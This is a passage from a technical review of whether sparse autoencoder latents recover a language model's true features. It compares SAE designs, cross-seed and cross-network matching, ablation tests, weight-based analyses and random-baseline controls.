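This fits the theory, but common latents also recur more reliably between training runs that use the same text and different seeds. A more specific test would take latents that are equally common in the first collection and check whether those also common in the second are more likely to match.

### What each design assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes SAE designs by the region of activation space in which each latent is active. In a ReLU SAE, each latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates inputs containing that concept from all others. JumpReLU, which keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero, has the same limitation. An L1 penalty also biases the SAE towards combinations of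 features.

In a TopK SAE, only the k largest latents stay active, so the region of inputs that activates a latent also depends on the other latents. These regions are roughly pyramids that widen from the origin, so TopK separates concepts by angle. Because k is fixed, TopK also works best if every concept requires the same number of latents.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, which measures an activation's distance from each point in a learned list. The nearest points get positive coefficients that sum to 1, and the rest get zero. SpaDE therefore assumes that each concept occupies its own neighbourhood.

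Suppose the activations form three tight clusters on a line, at −3, 1 and 3. A ReLU latent is active on a half-line, and any half-line that contains 1 also contains −3 or 3, so no single latent can isolate the middle cluster. TopK can't separate 1 from 3 if its encoder has no offsets, because both clusters lie in the same direction from the origin, so the same latents are selected for both. SpaDE can separate all three by placing a point at each cluster.

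But it isn't obvious that SpaDE has found the right units. A ReLU SAE can reconstruct all three clusters perfectly with two latents, one pointing left and one pointing right, if the right-hand latent has a strength of 1 for one cluster and 3 for the other. This is the natural description under the linear model, where those two clusters are weak and strong cases of one feature. SpaDE also reconstructs all three clusters perfectly, but with three latents. The activations alone don't determine whether distance from the origin measures a feature's strength or distinguishes one feature from another.

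Bhalla and colleagues draw the same distinction between methods that treat concepts as directions and methods that treat them as points. SpaDE's points at 1 and 3 have a cosine similarity of 1, so a comparison of directions would treat them as duplicates even though they are never active together. Analysts therefore need to compare latents from such different designs by when they are active.

In a two-dimensional test with artificial clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU latents detected a cluster perfectly when a straight line could separate it from the rest. When no line could do so, their F1 scores stayed below about 0.5. SpaDE's best latents detected both kinds of cluster perfectly. In another test, five clusters filled subspaces of 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other designs used more latents for clusters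 with more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues found a similar ranking on real activations. They trained a small transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar, and some SpaDE latents perfectly detected parts of speech from its activations. On activations from the image model DINOv2, SpaDE's best latents matched image classes more closely than those of the other designs. They conclude that SAE designs aren't interchangeable and that no single design will suit every network.

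This conclusion is about methods and is compatible with a canonical basis. The artificial data had a right answer by construction, and some designs missed it because their assumptions were wrong. The tests also favour SpaDE, because each input contained only one of the concepts of interest. An activation in a language model is supposed to be a sum of many features, so a method that looks for separate clusters may do less well there.

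### Why agreement between designs counts for more

A bias in an autoencoder's design can produce the same artefact in every run. If an L1 penalty merges "blue" and "square" into one latent, changing the seed is unlikely to separate them, but switching to a TopK SAE with room for two active latents might. If both designs find the same merged latent, the L1 penalty is less likely to be the cause.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a true feature reappears in 90% of TopK runs and 70% of L1 runs, while an artefact of TopK reappears in 80% of TopK runs and 10% of L1 runs. Finding a TopK latent in a second TopK run then multiplies the odds that it is a true feature by about 1.1 (0.9/0.8), while finding it in an L1 run multiplies them by 7 (0.7/0.1).

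The factor would be smaller for designs that share more assumptions. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs all rebuild activations by adding scaled directions and minimise squared error, so they might all split a curved feature into similar pieces even if the curve is the better unit. Disagreement between designs is hard to interpret if one of them is a poor fit for the activations. An analyst should first check that both designs can recover known features from artificial data that resemble the real activations.

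Researchers match latents across autoencoder designs less often than across seeds. The closest comparison is a study of Llama 3.1 8B by Bhalla and colleagues, in which the codes for a single curve agreed much better across different SAEs than the SAEs' directions did.

A more informative experiment would measure agreement within and between designs on the same activations. If two TopK runs with different seeds share 60% of their latents, and a TopK run and an L1 run share 55%, the choice of design has little effect on which latents are found. If the TopK and L1 runs share only 20%, most of the agreement between the two TopK runs comes from their shared design.

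### Matching latents across networks

Cosine similarity can't compare latents from networks with different numbers of dimensions. Even when two networks have the same number of dimensions, their coordinates can differ by an arbitrary rotation. If one network represents French along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), the similarity is zero even if the two features are active on exactly the same texts.

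Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, replace this comparison with a procedure in three steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly. The models must split text into the same tokens for this to work.
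2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs whose top five tokens have no keyword in common, and pairs that share a partner.
3. Compare the geometry of the remaining latents with measures that a rotation doesn't affect.

One of these measures, representational similarity analysis (RSA), computes the distances between all the latents in one SAE and between their partners in the other, then correlates the two rankings of distances. The score is high if, for example, "Monday" is close to "Tuesday" and far from "copper" in both networks. The other, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), reduces each set of directions to its main axes, finds the combinations of axes that correlate most strongly across the paired latents, and averages those correlations.

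Similarity was highest between middle layers. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of the larger Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA gave 0.195, compared with less than 0.001. Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents for particular kinds of concept:

| Concepts | Pythia-70M and 160M: latents | SVCCA | Shuffled pairs | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B: latents | SVCCA | Shuffled pairs |
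|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All of these scores except the one for countries in the Gemma models were significantly above the shuffled baseline. The networks' latents therefore have related arrangements. Lan and colleagues were testing the hypothesis that these arrangements are similar even if the SAEs learn different features, and they don't claim to measure whether networks have the same true features.

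This is weak evidence for a shared list of features. The filters usually keep only about 20% of pairs, and one of them selects pairs that respond to the same words. SVCCA also allows one set of directions to be stretched and sheared to fit the other. RSA doesn't allow this, and it gives much lower scores.

The pairing step may also produce false matches. For the Pythia models, Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens and SAEs with 32,768 latents. Two latents, one from each network, correlate perfectly if both are active on the same token and no other. Such a pair would also pass the filter for common keywords. Shuffling the finished pairs doesn't measure how often such matches occur.

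Peng and colleagues largely avoided this problem by correlating activations on 89 million texts. Of the 131,072 latents in their widest Gemini SAE, about 11,000 (8%) had a partner in the Nemotron SAE with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The matches include latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and trigonometric half-angle identities. Without a second SAE training run at the same width on each network, it isn't clear how many latents went unmatched because the networks differ and how many because the SAEs do.

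The same statistics may also predict which latents are repeatable in different networks. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M to predict which latents recur across seeds, using statistics such as crowding, and then applied it to GPT-2. After they rescaled the statistics, it ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 77% of the time, compared with 82% for a classifier trained on GPT-2. The two networks could still have entirely different latents.

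### Joint training and retraining

Some methods train one SAE on several networks at once. A crosscoder for two networks, with activations f₁ and f₂ on the same input, computes one code and uses a separate dictionary to reconstruct each activation:

ẑ = σ(W₁f₁ + W₂f₂ + b)

f̂₁ = D₁ẑ and f̂₂ = D₂ẑ

A latent counts as shared if its vectors in both dictionaries are sizeable. A universal SAE encodes one network's activation at a time and uses that code to reconstruct the activations of all the networks. Lan and colleagues describe both methods as ways to capture individual features that models share.

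The joint loss can make features look more similar than they are. Suppose each of two networks has one feature that is active at strength 1 on 100 inputs, and 90 of these inputs are the same. If a crosscoder has only one latent for these features, it could represent just the first network's feature, which would leave a total squared error of 100 from the second. It could instead use the latent for both. This gives no error on the 90 shared inputs. On the 20 inputs where only one feature is active, the best coefficient is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.5 per input, or 10 in total. The shared latent therefore has a much lower loss, although the features differ on 20 of the 110 inputs.

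To check for this, an analyst could train a separate SAE on each network and see whether the same latent appears in both. With a universal SAE, the analyst could also compute the latent's strength from each network alone and compare the two values. If they often disagree, the networks probably don't share that feature. Close agreement is stronger evidence, but it could still result from the SAE's training, because the SAE learned to represent both networks with one code.

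Comparing models of different sizes changes several things at once, whereas retraining the same network on the same data from different initial weights would isolate the effect of the network's seed. Bricken and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2023 with two one-layer language models, and found latents in each whose activations correlated with those of latents in the other. For a larger model, one could train several SAEs on each of two such networks and match all latents by activity. If SAEs on different networks agreed less often than SAEs on the same network, the gap would estimate how much the features that SAEs can find depend on the network's training run. If there were no gap, retraining the network would have had little effect on those features.

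### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a common statistical model of reality as they scale, even if some learn from text and others from images. The evidence for it concerns which inputs a network represents as similar. This doesn't directly test whether networks share features, though one might expect them to if the hypothesis is right. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) also found, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that some of this evidence comes from the way researchers measured similarity.

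The problem is clearest for centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that compares the similarities between all the inputs in one network with those in another. It has a positive value even for unrelated networks, and the value grows with the number of dimensions d relative to the number of inputs n. For two unrelated round Gaussian clouds, the expected score is approximately

d/(n + d)

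With 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.11 for 128 dimensions and 0.89 for 8,192. Real activations vary more in some directions than others, which changes the numbers, but larger networks can still appear more similar just because they have more dimensions. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which input in one network corresponds to which input in the other. They repeated the whole analysis on shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and found the score τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. An observed score s above τ then becomes

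(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

and anything lower becomes zero.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned images. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with size. A different measure counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. By chance, this overlap would be about 1%. The measured overlap's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction.

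Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank kinds of agreement by strength. They place the original Platonic Representation Hypothesis at the top and the evidence for it from shared neighbours near the bottom. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise separates agreement about relations from agreement about distances, both between neighbours and across the whole set of inputs.

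Even if true, the original hypothesis would not establish a canonical basis. Rotating a cloud of activations preserves every distance, so all the distances could match across two networks and still not determine which directions form the basis, as in the round Gaussian cloud.

Two networks can also share every feature but differ in which texts are nearest neighbours. Suppose each network represents French and law along perpendicular directions, and we compare three texts that differ only in these two features: a French legal text, a French recipe and an English legal text. If the first network gives French a strength of 2 and law a strength of 1, the nearest neighbour of the French legal text is the French recipe. If the second network reverses the strengths, the nearest neighbour is the English legal text, even though each feature is active on the same texts in both networks. Evidence that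 networks share features therefore has to come from matching the features themselves.

### Canonical and universal

Peng and colleagues suggest that networks may converge because they share a list of "platonic atoms", and that larger networks learn more of them. This doesn't follow from their uniqueness theorem, though the theorem makes it seem natural. The theorem compares different descriptions of one network's activations. If two networks each meet its conditions, each has its own unique dictionary, but the theorem doesn't require their codes to match.

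They compare shared features to concepts that nearly all human languages have a word for, such as "river" and "red". Languages may share these concepts because their speakers live in similar surroundings, and networks may likewise share features because they process similar text. For example, the matches between Gemini and Nemotron include a latent for astragalus, a genus of plants. Such a latent could recur in any network that distinguishes texts mentioning the plant, whether or not the network uses that distinction for anything else.

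One control would be to train an SAE on the texts' word counts instead of network activations. If this SAE learned a latent with the same activity as the one the two networks shared, the text alone would be enough to explain the match. A shared latent that this SAE couldn't reproduce would be better evidence that the networks had learned to compute the same thing.

A mismatch between two networks' features is weak evidence against either network having a canonical basis. One network might represent a date as a month and a day of the month, while another represents it as one of 365 days of the year. Each network could still have a unique, complete and atomic dictionary, and its later layers could compute with exactly those units. Both dictionaries would then be canonical despite having no date features in common.

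## Whether the network itself uses the directions

When latents match across seeds, widths or networks, something in the activations probably determines them. Later layers may still not compute with them, since a network can pass along structure from its input without using it. To find out what a network uses, an analyst has to either change the activations and measure the output or examine the weights applied to them.

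### Three tests on two small networks

The two networks from the earlier example receive the same two-line cloud, with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and only positive strengths, but use it differently. Network A's next layer computes the two strengths separately, as x − 0.75y and 1.25y, and now applies a ReLU to each. Network B's next layer computes only x + 0.5y, which is 1 for both directions.

One test is to intervene on a latent, either by ablating it (setting its coefficient to zero) or by steering (adding a multiple of its direction to the activation). If the activation is (2, 0), ablating the first latent leaves (0, 0). Network A's first value falls from 2 to 0, and so does Network B's sum, so a large effect doesn't show that the network distinguishes this feature from others. Replacing 2d₁ with 2d₂ distinguishes the two networks, because it changes both of Network A's values but leaves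 Network B's sum at 2.

Steering along a wrong direction can also have a large effect, so the evidence for d₁ is that its effect is specific. Moving one unit along d₁ raises the first of Network A's values by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, while moving one unit along the first principal component, (0.89, 0.45), raises both by 0.56.

Another test is to train a dictionary to preserve the network's output instead of its activations. In Network B, one latent is enough to preserve the output, although reconstructing the activations takes two. But the output barely constrains that latent's direction, because moving the activations along (1, −2) doesn't change it. With a suitable coefficient, d₁, d₂ and (0.89, 0.45) all give the right sum. An L1 penalty would favour (0.89, 0.45) because it changes the sum most per unit of coefficient, but that direction is neither of the features that generated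 the activations.

A third test compares latents with the weights that read them. Network A's first value comes from the reading direction (1, −0.75), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with d₁. The two differ because the reading direction must be orthogonal to d₂, and d₁ is not. An analyst who expected a similarity of 1 would reject a correct dictionary. Applying the weights to each latent avoids this problem, since d₁ gives the values 1 and 0, and d₂ gives 0 and 1.

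### How much of a feature one latent carries

The effect of ablating a latent depends on the other latents in its dictionary. Suppose one SAE represents a feature of strength 2 with a single latent, and another SAE represents it with two almost parallel latents of strength 1 each. Both reconstruct the activation equally well, but ablating one latent removes the whole feature in the first SAE and half of it in the second.

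In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that were each tied to one token. Ablating such a latent should lower the model's logit for that token (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities). They selected latents whose decoder direction was much closer to one token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the network's input, than to any other token's. As controls, they ablated latents from the same SAE with similar activation strengths. Across seven combinations of model and SAE collection, ablating the single-token latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating the controls did in 178 of 208 layers.

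Some of this effect is expected from the selection rule. In models that use the same vectors to read and predict tokens, a latent that points towards a token's embedding raises that token's logit almost automatically. Cho and colleagues therefore added controls with similar alignment to the embeddings, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases. The ablations show that these latents matter, but not that the dictionary is unique, since any dictionary that represents which token is present is likely to have latents that pass the same test.

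A comparison of two SAE collections on the same networks bears more directly on uniqueness. Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of latents for the same tokens on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, with one latent in each pair from Gemma Scope and the other from a set of BatchTopK SAEs. Ablating the BatchTopK latent disturbed later layers more than ablating the Gemma Scope latent. On Gemma 3 1B, ablating the BatchTopK latents significantly affected the token's logit in 18 of 25 layers, compared with only 9 of 26 for the Gemma Scope latents. The network was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the SAEs, and whether a token's latent is necessary therefore depends partly on which dictionary is used.

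A stronger claim in the paper's abstract is that latents from a third collection, LlamaScope, are redundant "on the same base model". Ablating a LlamaScope latent left the token's rank within twice its previous value in 96% to 98% of cases, compared with 62% to 91% for the Gemma Scope latents. But the LlamaScope SAEs were for Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model, while the other SAEs were for Gemma and GPT-2, so the difference could come from the networks as easily as from the SAEs.

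### Matched latents that never activate

A latent can point in almost exactly the right direction without responding to the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found such cases in a toy network that compressed 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them. A TopK SAE with 128 latents and k = 4 seemed to recover all 22, since each had a latent with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But two of those latents were never active when their feature was present on its own, despite similarities above 0.999.

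Superposition explains both cases. The toy network stored some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A latent that points along the first feature in a pair has a similarity of almost 1 to that feature and almost −1 to the second, so comparing absolute similarities counts it as a match for both. But the encoder produces only positive coefficients, so the latent responds only to the first feature. Ablating the latent did not affect the second feature, whereas steering with a negative coefficient raised the second feature's output strongly and specifically.

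A comparison that kept the sign would have rejected these matches, so the problem lies more in the matching rule than in the dictionary. A latent with positive coefficients also can't reconstruct an activation that points in the opposite direction. If the SAE reconstructed the second feature at all, other latents must have reconstructed it.

Bal found that 17 of 22 features (77%) were causally inert in a poor SAE with k = 13, when each feature was paired with its closest latent, however dissimilar. Bal overstates this result in the abstract, writing that up to 77% of features that pass the 0.90 threshold in a poor SAE are inert. Bal names only one of the 17 as passing, with a similarity of 0.92. In a more controlled rerun, 3 of the 18 features that passed were inert in the poor SAE, along with 2 of 22 in the good one. All five belonged to opposite pairs.

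The same audit of a published GPT-2 SAE estimated a direction for each of 83 concepts from example prompts. Only seven of these directions had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5, and for one of the seven, that latent never activated. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often this failure occurs, but checking whether a latent is active when it should be is easy. Lim and colleagues found high correlations between the activations of matched latents, which suggests that the failure is uncommon among latents that recur across seeds.

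### What happens at the output

Ablating a latent always moves the activation along the same line, but later layers can turn that movement into different changes in the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in Gemma 2 2B using three SAE designs on the same layer, each with about 65,000 latents.

They began with four tasks that the model has to work out from context, such as repeating the word that followed a random sequence earlier in the prompt. For each task, they selected latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples and removed them together, using only examples the model had answered correctly. The table gives the number of latents removed and the remaining accuracy, with the average accuracy after removing equally many similarly active latents in brackets. Matryoshka SAEs are a BatchTopK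 variant that trains several nested dictionaries at once.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a sequence | 5 latents: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5 latents: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4 latents: 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Find the label for certain words | 25 latents: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9 latents: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14 latents: 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Complete a made-up rule | 78 latents: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22 latents: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20 latents: 17.9% (92.1%) |
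| Translate a word | 27 latents: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14 latents: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16 latents: 66.0% (97.5%) |

The selected latents clearly matter to these tasks. But the three SAEs distribute the tasks very differently across their latents, even though they describe the same activations. Removing five TopK latents lowers accuracy on the copying task by 35 percentage points, while removing five ReLU latents lowers it by 4. Either the ReLU SAE spreads the same operation over more latents, or the selection rule misses the latents that perform it. In both cases, the number of latents that perform an operation doesn't reliably show how many parts the network uses for it.

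Hoang and colleagues then removed each latent separately in up to 64 contexts and recorded how all the logits changed. If those changes always point the same way, their average pairwise cosine similarity is 1. The four tasks gave 239 results, counting a latent once for each task that selected it. The changes had one consistent direction in only three results and stayed within a low-dimensional subspace in another three. In the rest, they were diffuse or fitted no defined pattern.

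Hoang and colleagues found similar results for latents associated with a city's country, which they chose because stored facts might have more uniform effects than copying. Of the 10,632 latents with enough data, 25 had a single consistent direction. Low-dimensional patterns were more common, at 14% for ReLU, 36% for TopK and 30% for Matryoshka SAEs.

These results are evidence that a latent's effect on the model's output isn't fixed, but they reveal little about whether the latent is a real unit. A unit that copies a word, for example, should raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and for "car" in another. Hoang and colleagues compare such latents to pointers in a computer program, which refer to a value stored elsewhere. It would be fairer to require a latent in a middle layer to have a consistent effect on the next layer than on the logits.

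### Dictionaries trained on the output

Reconstruction error treats all parts of an activation alike, whether or not they affect the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to correct this by training SAEs on the network's predictions. In their end-to-end method, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, and the rest of the network runs on it with its weights frozen. If y is the network's original output distribution and ŷ the new one, training minimises

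KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ|ẑᵢ|

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The second is the usual L1 penalty, with strength φ.

An SAE could achieve a low loss by changing the later layers' activations in ways that happen to produce the same predictions. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a third kind of SAE, which also had to reproduce the original activations at every later layer. They compared all three kinds on layer 6 of GPT-2, using SAEs that raised the model's prediction loss by similar amounts.

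| What the SAE learns to match | Average active latents | Live latents | Rise in prediction loss | Do similar latents recur across seeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | Yes |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | No |
| Output and activations at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | Yes |

The SAE trained on the output needed fewer than half as many active latents as the ordinary SAE. An ordinary SAE therefore devotes much of its capacity to parts of the activation that hardly affect the model's predictions. This is good evidence that a dictionary can describe activations well without describing what the network uses.

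The seed comparison is more troubling for a functional definition of "canonical". SAEs trained only on the output learned quite different latents from different seeds, although they preserved the predictions about equally well. They also changed the network's later-layer activations much more than the other two kinds of SAE did. Evidently, many different dictionaries can produce nearly the same output. An L1 penalty removes the freedom in Network B but not this freedom, probably because the later layers are nonlinear and offer more ways to reach the same output than a single sum does. Poor optimisation may also contribute to the differences between seeds.

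Requiring the dictionary to reproduce the right activations at later layers restored agreement between seeds. But the resulting dictionary only partly matched the ordinary one, since the similarities between their latents fell into two groups, one high and one low. Both objectives therefore give repeatable latents, but some of those latents differ between the two. The latents that recur under both objectives are better candidates for features, because they help to describe the activations and also preserve what later layers compute from them.

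Some of a network's computation may also bypass the latents. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant part of the measured causal effects passed through the SAE's reconstruction error. Ablating every latent one at a time would miss those effects.

### Latents and the weights that read them

Weights can show which directions matter in a network without any input text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use weights to study latents in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They multiply each latent's decoder direction by the output weights to find the tokens whose logits it raises, and its encoder direction by the token embeddings to find the tokens that activate it. They count a latent as "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on few tokens.

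The share of semantic latents changes with depth in a way that reflects the network's design. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to read and predict tokens, and its share of semantic latents is high in the first and last layers and lower in between. Llama 3.1 8B uses separate vectors, and its latents align with input tokens in early layers and with output tokens in late layers, where more than half pass the threshold to count as semantic. The absolute shares are less informative than this pattern because Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of a reference layer.

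They also examine attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a query from one token's activation and a key from another's, and their dot product determines how much the first token attends to the second. If latent i is active on the first token and latent j on the second, their contribution to this score is

(W_Q dᵢ) · (W_K dⱼ) / √h

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key weights and h is its number of dimensions. Some latents concentrate nearly all of their simulated attention on ten or fewer others. In Gemma 2, the number of such specialists rises and falls every two layers, matching the network's alternation between local and full attention. Llama 3.1 has no such alternation, and its latents show no such pattern.

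Ablation confirmed both kinds of prediction. Removing a semantic latent changed the logit of its main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a control latent active at the same position. Removing an attention specialist changed the relevant attention more than removing a control did, by a median factor of at least 43 for queries and 9 for keys.

In every case, though, the control was another latent from the same SAE. The experiments show that one can use the weights to predict what a latent does, and that latents in one dictionary do different things, but not that this dictionary fits the weights better than another would. In any set of directions that spans the same space, some line up with output tokens or attention heads more closely than others. Applying Liu and Deng's measures to a second dictionary with the same reconstruction error,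 or to a rotated copy of the first, could answer the question.

### Singular vectors of attention heads

Attention heads also supply candidate directions of their own. Let Ω be the matrix that combines a head's query and key weights, so that the attention score between activations r and s is r·Ωs before scaling. The singular value decomposition breaks this score into separate terms:

r·Ωs = Σ σₖ (r·uₖ)(vₖ·s)

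Each term multiplies the component of r along uₖ by the component of s along vₖ, then scales the product by the singular value σₖ. The directions uₖ are perpendicular to each other, as are the vₖ. If the singular values are all different, the network's weights determine every pair (uₖ, vₖ) up to sign, so finding them requires no random seed or choice of dictionary width.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) examine whether these directions correspond to features. They added an attention head to Elhage and colleagues' toy model and trained it to attend whenever the first token contained one chosen feature and the second contained another. After training, the head's leading singular vectors pointed along those two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, all 40 features in those pairs lined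 up with singular vectors. Training had also made these features perpendicular to the others, which reduced interference.

For a head that detects a single pair, they prove that the first singular vector is proportional to

Σ⁻¹x, where Σ = XXᵀ

Here x is the direction of the feature to detect, and the columns of X are the directions of all the features. If the features spread evenly in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vector points exactly along x. Otherwise the singular vector tilts away from x, which avoids interference from the other features. For d₁ and d₂ in the two-line cloud, the formula gives (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), which are the directions that Network A reads. A correct dictionary should therefore sometimes produce latents that don't perfectly match the singular vectors.

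In real networks, the true features aren't available for comparison, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. If a head attends because of a few features, and its singular vectors align with them, a few terms of the sum should supply most of the attention score. They measured this in Pythia-160M on sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. If aₖ is the k-th of n terms, their measure is

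(mean |aₖ|)² / mean aₖ²

This measure is 1 if all terms are equally large and 1/n if only one is non-zero. The terms became much more concentrated during training. When Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the concentration disappeared.

The rotation makes this a test of particular directions, unlike the ablation studies. The early training checkpoints are also a control, since a nearly untrained network lacks the effect. A second result is weaker evidence. In most cases, the few largest terms (between one and four in Pythia) were enough to reach the full score, but this can happen even when the remaining terms are large, because terms of opposite sign can cancel. For example, if the terms are 5, 3, −4 and −3, the total is 1, and the first term alone exceeds it.

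The evidence from singular vectors has limits. Franco and colleagues studied heads that earlier work had already linked to one task. A head's singular vectors must be perpendicular, so they can't align with more features than the head has dimensions, and features in superposition generally aren't perpendicular. Each GPT-2 layer has 12 heads with 64 dimensions each, which gives at most 768 pairs of vectors for a dictionary of 16,384 latents. Some vectors might also align with directions shared by many features.

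Even so, comparing the singular vectors with recurring SAE latents would be valuable. An SAE is trained on activations without using the weights that are then applied to them, and the decomposition uses only those weights. If the two sets of directions matched more often than rotated versions did, a shared bias in method would be an unlikely explanation.

### The same behaviour from different latents

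Two dictionaries can behave identically as a whole while their individual latents behave differently. In the earlier example of the circle of weekdays, one dictionary has latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and another has latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both reconstruct the point at 90 degrees, (0, 1), exactly, and ablating all three latents in either dictionary leaves (0, 0). The first dictionary uses mainly its latent at 120 degrees, and ablating only that latent leaves (0.58, 0). The second uses mainly its latent at 60 degrees, and ablating only that one leaves (−0.58, 0). A later layer that reads the horizontal coordinate would receive opposite changes from these two ablations.

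Groups of latents can therefore agree in function even when their individual members do not. This may be why Li's matched latents often had different effects when ablated, while Nelson and colleagues' SAE designs detected concepts about equally well. Concept detection can use any latents that carry the information, while Li's test compares the effect of each latent with that of its match.

If the network's true units were subspaces, ablating corresponding groups of latents from different runs should have the same effect even where their directions disagree. Group ablations would then be the right test, and single latents would be expected to disagree. If the true units were directions, single latents that recur should also have matching effects, and the share of Li's pairs with the same effect should rise towards 100% as the matching threshold gets stricter. Stable latents are a sensible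 place to look for this, because they mattered more to GPT-2's predictions than unstable ones in Gerasimov and colleagues' masking experiment.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

A test can only support a canonical basis if a network without one would fail it. Interpretability does badly by this standard, because many latents got high automatic interpretation scores even in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 with random weights.

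A random network preserves much of the structure in its input. Each token has its own embedding, which the layers scramble in a fixed way. Two occurrences of an unusual word therefore still produce similar activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word, and a language model can easily describe when the latent is active. But the network is untrained, so the latent can't be a unit it learned. A clear explanation shows that a latent follows a pattern in the text, but it is much weaker evidence that the network uses the pattern as a unit.

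Ablation needs the same control, because removing a latent from a random network also changes its output. Random later layers respond to movement in almost any direction. The specificity of the effect should differ between trained and random networks, as with the steering directions in Network A. Measuring it in both would show how much of it depends on training.

A second control keeps the network trained but leaves the dictionary's directions random. Hoang and colleagues report that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) tested SAEs with encoders and decoders frozen at their random initial values. These SAEs performed comparably to fully trained ones at causal editing (changing a model's answer by changing latents) and sparse probing (detecting a concept from a few latents).

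Those random directions can't have been close to the network's features. Among 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations, the one closest to any given feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it. Success at these tasks must therefore have another cause, such as the freedom to choose the most useful latents from a large pool and combine them. Trained SAEs may still describe the network better, but results on these two tasks can't establish that they do.

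Successful steering is similarly inconclusive, because a direction that reliably changes a model's behaviour may be useful without being one of the model's own units. Hoang and colleagues also note work in which simpler methods often steered models better than SAE latents did.

### Which results depend on the dictionary

If two dictionaries give the same reconstruction f̂ for every input, any measurement that depends only on f̂ gives the same result for both. The rise in prediction loss that Braun and colleagues measure depends only on f̂, so it can show that a dictionary leaves out something the network uses, but it can't distinguish between two dictionaries that both include everything the network uses. Interventions on a whole subspace, including steering along a curve inside it, are nearly as limited. They can support the claim that the subspace matters, but the results would fit any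 dictionary whose latents span it.

The effect of a single latent depends on the dictionary, but a large effect is weak evidence for that dictionary because rival dictionaries also contain influential latents. Stronger evidence has to come from comparing dictionaries on the same measure, such as how many latents each part of the next layer depends on.

In Network A, each of the two values depends on one latent if the dictionary is d₁ and d₂, but on both latents if the dictionary is the two principal components, (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). Because the layer applies a ReLU to each value separately, an analyst can't remove this difference by redefining the values. Counting these dependencies therefore favours the dictionary that the network uses.

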